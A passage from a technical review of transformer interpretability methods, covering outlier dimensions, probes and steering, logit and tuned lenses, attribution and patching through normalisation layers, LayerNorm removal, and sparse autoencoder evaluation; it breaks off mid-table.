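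Outlier dimensions can also carry information about a specific task or topic. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) showed that after fine-tuning, a simple threshold on one outlier coordinate could do the task almost as well as the full model. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) report topic-specific coordinates in models without task-specific fine-tuning. They zeroed one coordinate at a time in every layer and tested the models on 57 school and university subjects. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 2106 responded to biological terms such as "ATP", and coordinate 1046 to numbers and mathematical symbols.

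The large drop in Qwen is weak evidence that the coordinate stores knowledge, because zeroing a massive activation also removes a constant that the model relies on. Roh and colleagues did not try replacing the activation with its average. Their token-level results are more convincing. On a biology question, Gemma's coordinate 334 had a value of 2,048 at the start token, but it also reached about 130 to 147 at "biology", "Krebs" and "respiration". Deleting that coordinate to remove the spike therefore also deletes a topic signal.

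### Why middle layers look compressed

Researchers often summarise a layer by how evenly its vectors spread over the available directions. They stack the vectors of a text's tokens into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ and calculate its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along direction $j$. The entropy is close to zero when one direction dominates. In many models it falls steeply in the middle layers and rises again near the final layers. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) interprets this "compression valley" as a collapse of the token representations into a few dimensions.

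One long token is enough to produce the valley, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first token alone puts $M$ along its own direction, and the strongest direction must hold at least as much, so

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

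Suppose a text has 1,001 tokens and the first vector is 1,000 times longer than each of the others. Then $M$ is 1,000 times $R$, $p_1$ is at least 0.999, and the entropy is at most about 0.02 bits out of a possible 10. These bounds hold however varied the other 1,000 vectors are.

An experiment on Llama 3 8B confirmed the cause. When the researchers stopped the first MLP from adding its output to the first token, the entropy stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently. Its first token's vector is long from the start, and the other tokens' vectors shrink.

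Low entropy is a poor reason to avoid a layer when placing a probe. In tests by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, linear probes did best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where entropy was lowest. They suggest that compression helps these tasks, but their theorem makes that doubtful, since a single token with a long vector can lower the entropy without changing any other token's vector.

Middle layers are not always best either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for a token's identity and several tests of meaning gave weak results at 40% to 60% of depth, and that the strongest layers came later. The models included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Part of the dip may come from averaging all token vectors into one sentence vector, because a spiking first token would dominate the average. But averaging cannot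 explain the weak token-identity probes, which read one token at a time. For Evo, a model of DNA sequences, *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the layer just before the spike appears. Because these results are mixed, it is safer to train a probe at every layer, without the spiking tokens, and compare accuracy on held-out data.

### How growing vectors affect probes and steering

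The activation vectors of ordinary tokens also get longer with depth, though more gradually. If $n$ blocks each add an unrelated vector of length $c$, the sum has a length of about $c\sqrt{n}$. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this calculation to justify scaling down the residual stream. The sum grows faster if the blocks' outputs point in similar directions.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the residual stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, almost a factor of five in total. They tentatively suggest that writing new information at a larger size is easier than erasing old information, because a block receives only the normalised vector and so cannot easily compute how much to subtract. The growth also does the model little harm because, as McClendon and colleagues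 point out, the next block uses mainly the vector's direction. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the vectors shrink in certain layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in every model it tested, but the rate varied even within one model family.

Growth changes how strongly a penalty restrains a probe. Many studies fit a logistic probe at each layer with a penalty on large weights, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. Such a probe minimises

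$$\sum_n \text{loss}(w \cdot x_n + b,\; y_n) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_n$ is the label of example $n$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all activations become $k$ times larger, the weights $w/k$ give exactly the same predictions, but their penalty is $k^2$ times smaller. A fivefold increase in length thus weakens the penalty 25-fold. A probe may then seem to improve with depth only because the penalty has less effect, or seem to get worse because it overfits. The same algebra applies to single coordinates: one whose values are 1,000 times smaller than another's needs weights 1,000 times larger for the same effect, at a million times the penalty. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling each layer to a common size, or by choosing $\lambda$ separately for each layer on held-out data.

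Steering has a similar problem. To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector that stands for some concept to the residual stream and observes how the output changes. A vector of length 10 is a large push where the stream has length 20 and a small one where it has length 200. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction $c$ of the stream's length:

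$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\, \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw coefficient but reports the relative strength beside it.

The choice of length in this formula matters when some tokens spike. In Llama 2 7B, a spiking token's activation has a length of about 3,000, and an ordinary token's has a length of about 20. If one token in 128 spikes, the average length is about 43, so a steering vector scaled to the average is more than twice as long as intended for ordinary tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own length instead, which avoids this error but would add a very large vector at any spiking token. Using the median length, or leaving spiking tokens alone, avoids both problems.

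Relative strength doesn't make layers fully comparable either. In a vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the stream had a length of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs were only 33 to 59 long. A push as long as the stream would have been about seven times the length of any difference in the data. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled the push in proportion to the stream, which was about 2.5 times longer at layer 24 of a small model than at layer 22. The text became incoherent at layer 24, even though the relative strength was the same.

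### Reading middle layers with the output matrix

Since every layer writes to the same residual stream, a researcher can apply the model's last step to an intermediate vector and see which token it favours. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if all later blocks added nothing.

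Normalisation removes the vector's overall length, so growth alone does not distort the logits. However, later blocks have larger outputs, which can change the vector's direction. The distortion is worse for spiking tokens, because the spike makes up almost all of the normalised vector that $W_U$ multiplies.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens can be unreliable. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured certain tokens, and in most layers its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

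Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the vector into the form that the last layer expects:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what later blocks add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for coordinates whose scale or role changes between layers. Training fits both to the model's final predictions instead of the correct answers, which should make the lens less likely to extract information that the model doesn't use. The tuned lens was more accurate and much less biased than the logit lens in the models tested. Outlier dimensions still limit how well a translator transfers between layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variance. Translators trained on layers with these outliers did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

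The choice of lens doesn't always affect the conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated an analysis with tuned lenses and found no significant change, though only with one training seed and 100 prompts. A larger risk is to conclude that information is missing because a lens fails to read it. On a set of school science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that logit-lens accuracy hardly rose until about halfway through the layers, whereas linear probes were already near their best in the middle layers.

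### Preparing activations for a probe

The mildest remedy is to drop the first token from the analysis, or every spiking token if the model has several. This leaves all other vectors unchanged and loses only the information in the dropped tokens, which matters if the researcher wants to probe a full stop that spikes.

The next step is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared this with other remedies by measuring how well cosine similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. The late layers had seemed worse than the middle ones, but did about as well after standardising. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions are large and also vary widely.

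Spiking tokens need to be removed before standardising. If one token in 128 has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate and the rest vary by about 0.3, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 225. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation to roughly 0.001 and hides whatever the coordinate contains at ordinary tokens. Even without spiking tokens, standardising discards the relative sizes of coordinates and amplifies those that are mostly noise. Clipping extreme values is a gentler option. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) limited the five most variable coordinates to three standard deviations from their means, in models whose largest coordinate held only about 9% of the variance on average.

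Removing the top direction, PC1, is the most drastic remedy and should come last. It deletes all variation along that direction, which may include information about word frequency or topic. Once the spikes are gone, PC1 may hold ordinary content. The result also depends on how many directions the researcher removes. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which generally helped, but in GPT-2's last layer no number they tried brought a significant improvement.

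A linear probe trained to convergence without a penalty needs no rescaling. If standardising divides a coordinate by 225, a weight 225 times as large gives the same predictions. Rescaling does change the result if the probe is trained with a penalty, if training stops early, or if the method relies on distances, as clustering does. Removing a direction can change any probe's result, because the weights cannot recover information that is no longer in the data.

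## Attributing and patching through normalisation layers

Attribution and patching, unlike probes, show which parts of a model produce its answer. Normalisation can distort their results, and the amount of distortion depends on where the normalisation layers sit and how much the researcher changes the activations.

### When the output is a sum of its parts

Let $F_0$ be the token's embedding and $F_k$ the recorded output of block $k$, for $k = 1, \dots, K$. A normalisation layer divides by the RMS $s$ and multiplies by a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ that holds the learned scaling $\gamma$. In a pre-norm model, the final residual vector is the sum $F_0 + F_1 + \dots + F_K$, so the last normalisation layer's $s$ is the only obstacle to an exact split into components.

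In a post-norm model, every later normalisation layer rescales what a block has added. Writing out all the steps gives

$$h_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(\prod_{j=\max(k,1)}^{K}\frac{\Gamma_j}{s_j}\right)F_k$$

This is still a sum, but the factor in front of an early block contains one divisor for each later block. Suppose every learned scaling is 1 and every block adds a vector orthogonal to the residual stream and equal to it in length. Each divisor is then $\sqrt{2}$, so in a 12-layer model with 24 blocks the embedding shrinks by a factor of $2^{12}$, or 4,096. Removing an early component also changes all the later divisors. Attributing the logits therefore requires holding 24 numbers fixed instead of one.

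Sandwich norm keeps the plain sum between blocks but rescales each term:

$$h_K = F_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Gamma_k\,\frac{F_k}{t_k}, \qquad t_k = \text{RMS}(F_k)$$

The outputs of whole blocks add up here as they do in pre-norm, but the heads of one attention block share the divisor $t_k$. If a block has two heads with perpendicular outputs of equal length, removing one divides $t_k$ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the other head's contribution grows by 41% even though its output before normalisation is unchanged. Google's Gemma 2 models use this arrangement, so attributing a logit to one of their heads involves both $t_k$ and the final $s$.

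Some newer designs replace the plain sum. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams in parallel and mix them with learned weights. The attention residuals of the Chinese company Moonshot AI let a block draw on earlier blocks' outputs through attention weights. In both cases block $k$ receives a weighted sum,

$$x_k = \sum_{j<k} w_{kj}\,F_j$$

whereas in an ordinary pre-norm model all the weights $w_{kj}$ are 1. Fixed weights merely add a known factor to each term. Weights that depend on the text are a bigger obstacle, because removing a component can change them, and attribution then has to hold them constant along with the divisors.

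### Folding and freezing

Most of what a normalisation layer does is linear, and researchers can fold these linear parts into the neighbouring weights, as Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. If a matrix $W$ follows the layer, $W\Gamma$ replaces it and absorbs the scaling $\Gamma$. LayerNorm's shift $\beta$ becomes part of the next layer's bias, and subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, so it can be folded in too. Only the division remains in the normalisation layer, and the folded model computes exactly the same function as the original.

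Freezing handles the division by recording each token's divisor in an ordinary run and treating it as a constant from then on, as direct logit attribution does. Keeping the divisor fixed causes an error when a component is removed, as a small example shows.

Suppose the final residual vector is (6, 8) and one head contributed (3, 0) to it. To keep the numbers simple, let the layer divide by the vector's length, which differs from the RMS only by the constant factor $\sqrt{d}$. The length is 10, so the normalised vector is (0.60, 0.80). Frozen attribution divides the head's output by the same 10, giving (0.30, 0), which implies that the head has no effect on the second coordinate. Removing the head changes the vector to (3, 8), which has length 8.54, so the normalised vector becomes (0.35, 0.94). The second coordinate rises from 0.80 to 0.94 even though the head wrote nothing to it.

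The same thing happens to logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change after an intervention on a head whose output feeds only the final normalisation layer:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta c$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the divisors before and after, and $\Delta c$ is the change in the head's frozen contribution. The first term multiplies the entire logit, so even a small change in the divisor matters. With a ratio of 1.02 and a logit of 15, it adds 0.3, which can exceed what the head itself contributed.

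Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error of frozen attribution in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they compared each head's frozen contribution to the correct next token with the exact effect of subtracting the head's output just before the final normalisation. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). However, subtracting a head's whole output usually changes the length of the vector being normalised more than swapping in a typical output would.

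This error is avoidable at the last layer. Computing the exact direct effect takes one subtraction and one new division per component, without rerunning the model. But the exact effects of all components no longer add up to the logit.

### Self-repair after a component is removed

Removing a component often does less damage than its contribution suggests. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated. This self-repair makes ablation (removing a component or replacing its output) an unreliable measure of importance.

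Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair in single heads on ordinary training text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. They found that the final normalisation layer plays a substantial part in this repair, although they had expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it.

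The cause is the first term in their formula. When a head strongly supports the correct token, its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The normalisation divisor fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output and on all of them when they used zeros. In this model the last attention block and the last MLP run in parallel, so changing the head cannot change the output of any other head or MLP. Setting one such head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

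Across several models, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each ratio to between 0% and 100%, which removes the cases where normalisation made the damage worse. They advise readers to treat the number as a sign that the effect exists. They also describe it as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct contribution.

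Part of the remaining self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron restored 10% of the contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt.

Softmax produces another kind of self-repair inside attention. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with the same value vector, lowering the score of one token moves its weight to the other and the output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that gradients miss the importance of such scores too. For a score $e_j$ with attention weight $a_j$,

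$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = a_j \sum_{k \ne j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit and $g_j$ is its gradient with respect to the weight $a_j$. If all tokens with noticeable weight affect the output equally, the differences vanish and so does the gradient. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they tested.

Rushing and Nanda call the normalisation mechanism a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual stream. It can occur even if the model has not learned to compensate for ablation. They recommend either avoiding zeros as replacement values or freezing the divisor during the ablation.

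### Removing normalisation from a trained model

A more radical solution is to remove the division altogether. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 Small by replacing each token's divisor with one constant, the average over many tokens. Doing so in every layer at once damaged the model irreparably. The model kept working when he made the change gradually and fine-tuned it along the way, which took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The first position and the end-of-text token needed a separate constant until near the end of the process, because their vectors are much longer.

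Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights. Their replacement for LayerNorm is

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation across tokens, fixed at the moment of removal. They begin with the normalisation before the first layer's MLP and continue through the MLPs of all later layers, with a few fine-tuning steps after each. The inputs to queries and keys come next, then the inputs to values, and the final normalisation layer goes last. An extra term in the training loss penalises tokens whose standard deviation differs from the average, which makes a single constant fit better. GPT-2 Small needed 300 steps of about half a million tokens each, and GPT-2 XL needed 800 steps and 26 GPU-hours. Training was still fragile. Gradients sometimes exploded,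 mostly during the removal from the value inputs, and the larger models required a costly search for suitable settings.

A staged schedule is not essential. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the layers together. For RMSNorm, the layer becomes

$$g\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma + (1-g)\,c\,x \odot \tilde\gamma$$

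where $c$ is a constant and $\tilde\gamma$ a second learned scaling. The gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training, and what remains is a fixed scaling that folds into the next matrix. The table compares the results on filtered text from The Pile, a large public training set. The values are prediction losses, so lower is better, and the control is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm left in place.

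| GPT-2 model | Original | Control | No LayerNorm (Baroni and colleagues) | Only final LayerNorm (Kanavalau and colleagues) | No LayerNorm (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.837 | 2.842 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.594 | 2.619 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.491 | 2.481 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.384 | 2.400 |

Baroni and colleagues' models are 0.03 to 0.1 worse than the originals. Part of this difference comes from fine-tuning, since the gap to the control is only 0.01 to 0.06. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, which suggests normalisation gives these models a small lasting benefit.

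On unfiltered text, Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. In each, the problem began when a character such as a tab or a form feed followed a line break, a combination missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens later climbed past a million. On most text the model did almost as well as the original, with a median loss of 1.09 against 1.01. Dividing by the vector's own size would have prevented such an extreme loss, because it limits how large the logits can get. Removing normalisation doesn't inevitably cause this failure, however. Kanavalau and colleagues' two versions of GPT-2 XL had losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on unfiltered Pile text.

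The final normalisation layer is the hardest to remove. Training rewards a model for giving the correct token a high probability, and once that token has the highest logit, enlarging all the logits raises its probability further. With two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the correct token has a probability of 88%. Doubling the logits raises this to 98%, even though the model has learned nothing new. A final normalisation layer prevents this because lengthening the vector it receives doesn't change the logits. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the layer without a substitute, the logits grew rapidly. They controlled this growth by adding a loss term that penalises the final vector when its size differs from a fixed target.

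When the two teams removed normalisation from existing pretrained models, they used only GPT-2, a design from 2019. Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, as in most current models, and faded out the normalisation during training. These models had 1 to 30 million weights, and those that kept the final normalisation layer had losses 0.7% to 1.5% higher than models with full normalisation. Large modern models could be much harder to convert because of massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the RMS of a token with massive activations is around 150 times that of an ordinary token, so scaling by a constant that suits ordinary tokens would make the next block's input far too large at these tokens. Kanavalau and colleagues leave open how well their method handles such outliers.

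### What changes inside a model without normalisation

Without the division in the final normalisation layer, frozen attribution and the exact direct effect are the same calculation, so the error falls from 49% in GPT-2 Small to 0. The error rose to 58% in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning can't explain the improvement.

Removing LayerNorm also changes some of the model's internal structure. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues' extra loss term pushes vectors towards equal size, but they saw the same change in the first token's vector without it. Attention sinks mostly survive, with the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falling only from 55% to 45%. This agrees with Chen and Yao's finding that sinks can persist when the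 spikes shrink.

The removal also disables confidence neurons, which sit in the last MLP and depend on normalisation for their effect. They write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. These vectors barely change any logit directly, but they lengthen the residual vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less certain without changing the ranking of tokens. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the residual vector becomes 1.5 times longer, the logits shrink to 2.67, 1.33 and 0, and the probabilities become 75%, 20% and 5%.

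When Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium with their average values, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of uncertainty) changed by over 3%, but the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons still had large weights but could no longer influence the output.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The effect was slight in GPT-2 XL, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.022 to 0.025, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy more than removing LayerNorm did. Disabled confidence neurons probably explain only part of why the models predict worse. When the researchers switched off these neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched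 that of the model without LayerNorm, but its loss was still about 0.06 lower.

### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Attribution patching uses gradients, which take normalisation into account for small changes. In the earlier example, the gradient of the second normalised coordinate with respect to the first raw coordinate is −0.048. Subtracting 3 from the first raw coordinate should therefore raise the second normalised coordinate by 0.144, close to the true increase of 0.136. If a patch instead raises the first raw coordinate from 6 to 30, the second normalised coordinate should fall to −0.35 based on the gradient, but it falls only to 0.26, and no change to the first raw coordinate could make it negative.

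Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching in 2023, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for the method. Baroni and colleagues therefore expected attribution patching to work better on their GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. They tested this on indirect object identification, using 480 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They patched the residual stream before every layer, where attribution patching is known to perform badly, and compared its estimates with real activation patching. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. Most of the error must therefore come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

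Zhang and Wang (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of the estimate is

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. They found that this curvature comes from how the later network responds. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with it, and a correction based on that local curvature left errors of over 750%. They treat normalisation layers as nearly linear in their usual range, which fits the GPT-2 result, though they didn't test the layers separately.

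Their evaluation covers 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion weights. For the five components with the largest true effects, the errors were between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The table gives some of these errors and those that remained after Zhang and Wang added the curvature term, either in one step or in five smaller ones. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year.

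| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction works well on some tasks but hardly at all on factual recall, where Zhang and Wang replaced a word in the prompt with a random one. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single corrected step overshot and doubled the error.

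To predict which estimates will be wrong, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were actually that far off. For example, a head in GPT-2's fifth layer that detects repeated names ranked 7th in importance under real patching but only 27th under attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

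For attention heads, the correction seems hard to justify, because computing the curvature term for one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while actually patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The reliability ratio requires the same curvature term.

Other methods change how gradients flow backwards through the network. Edin and colleagues treat the normalisation divisor as a constant in the backward pass, so the estimate excludes normalisation's compensation. They tested this by removing the input words their method ranked as most important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Without the frozen divisor, the score for Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions dropped from 0.69 to 0.36. Most other combinations also got worse, but for Qwen-2.5-3B the score rose from 0.61 to 0.67.

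Zhang and Wang found Edin and colleagues' full method less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. This is mostly because Edin and colleagues try to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together, whereas Zhang and Wang compare against patches of one component at a time. The full method also modifies the softmax gradients, so we can't tell from this comparison whether freezing the divisor helps or hurts.

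*RelP* (2025) proposes relevance patching, another replacement for the gradient. On 100 indirect-object prompts in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, its estimates agreed better with real patching than gradient-based estimates did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

### Choosing between freezing, patching and a normalisation-free model

Freezing is safe when the question is about a single recorded run, such as which heads account for a logit of 15. In a pre-norm model, this requires one frozen divisor per token. A sandwich-norm model also requires the divisor of each block's output, and a post-norm model requires all the later divisors. To then say what would happen without a head, the researcher has to recompute the final divisor without it. If $(s/s' - 1)$ times the logit is small compared with the head's contribution, the frozen value is a good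 enough estimate of the direct effect. Otherwise, the researcher should use the exact direct effect instead.

When a token has a massive activation, that activation almost entirely determines the token's normalisation divisor. Removing an ordinary component therefore barely changes the divisor, and freezing it is accurate. But in Llama 2 7B, a patch that removes the massive activations makes every other coordinate about 200 times larger after normalisation.

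Effects that pass through later blocks need real patching, because freezing the final divisor does not account for changes in attention and MLPs. Attribution patching can provide a first ranking as long as the shortlist is generous. In the GPT-2 example, a shortlist of 20 heads, the size of the known circuit, would have missed the head that attribution patching ranked 27th. Real patching of the top 40 would have found it with 40 runs per prompt instead of the 144 needed to test every head. Attribution patching often gives poor estimates for patches to the whole residual stream and for factual-recall tasks, so real patching is the better choice from the start in those cases.

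The replacement value should come from a related prompt or an average, since zeros distort the length of the residual stream most. Important patches are worth running twice, once with the normalisation divisors free to change and once with them frozen. The first run gives the full effect in the actual model, and the difference between the two runs is the part due to normalisation.

A normalisation-free version of a model is most useful for work that needs exact sums, such as tracing a path through many components. The GPT-2 versions are public and can stand in for the originals in a first analysis. However, their first-token vectors are shorter, their confidence neurons have no effect, and Heimersheim leaves open whether findings carry over to the originals. Researchers should therefore confirm any result by patching the original model, and should not use the normalisation-free version to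 study confidence, massive activations or attention sinks.

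## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders when one direction dominates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns by minimising squared error, so a few extreme tokens can determine most of what it learns and how well it seems to work. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan measured this effect by training SAEs on ten models. One SAE explained 99.96% of the variance in its layer but failed to explain a third of the variance outside the first principal component. In several models, most of the features that looked most important disappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random start.

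### How researchers train and score an SAE

Delisle and Tan mainly used TopK SAEs, a common design that turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$ and then into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-c)+b\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are learned, $c$ is the average activation plus a learned correction, and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length one. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature can add its direction but never subtract it. TopK keeps the $k = 64$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

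Two scores are common. One is the total error, the fraction of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

$$E_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The variance explained is one minus this. The other score, ablation damage, applies to single features. A researcher sets one feature to zero, puts the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation and measures how much the prediction loss rises. Researchers often pick the features with the greatest damage for closer study, for example when tracing a circuit.

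The ten models were GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Delisle and Tan took five million activations from the middle layer of each model and gave each SAE four times as many features as the activations have coordinates. They trained five SAEs per model from different random seeds, except for Llama-3.1-70B, which had two. Some later tests used three.

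### What the explained variance leaves out

The squared error splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. If $p$ is the PC1 share, then

$$E_{\text{total}} = p\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{content}}$$

The content error $E_{\text{content}}$ is the fraction of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE misses. Because PC1 dominates the squared error, training makes the SAE reconstruct it almost perfectly. Errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error in these SAEs, so the first term is negligible and

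$$E_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{1-p}$$

In GPT-2, PC1 holds 96.85% of the variance and the total error is 0.443%, so the content error is 0.00443 / 0.0315, or 14.1%, which matches the direct measurement. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance, so a total error of 0.037% corresponds to a content error of 33%, almost 900 times as large.

Total error is therefore a poor way to compare SAEs from different models or layers. Gemma-2-9B's total error is 180 times higher than Qwen-2.5-7B's, but its content error is lower, at 22%. Two SAEs trained on the same layer have the same factor $1/(1-p)$, so total error still ranks them correctly if both reconstruct PC1 well.

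The SAEs do capture much of the content. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan described each token by its 64 largest principal components outside PC1. This left a content error of 36% in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, compared with 14% and 32% for the SAEs on the same data.

### The most important features change from run to run

Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The table shows how often features recurred, both among all active features and among the 50 whose ablation did the most damage.

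| Model | PC1 share | Total error | Content error | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
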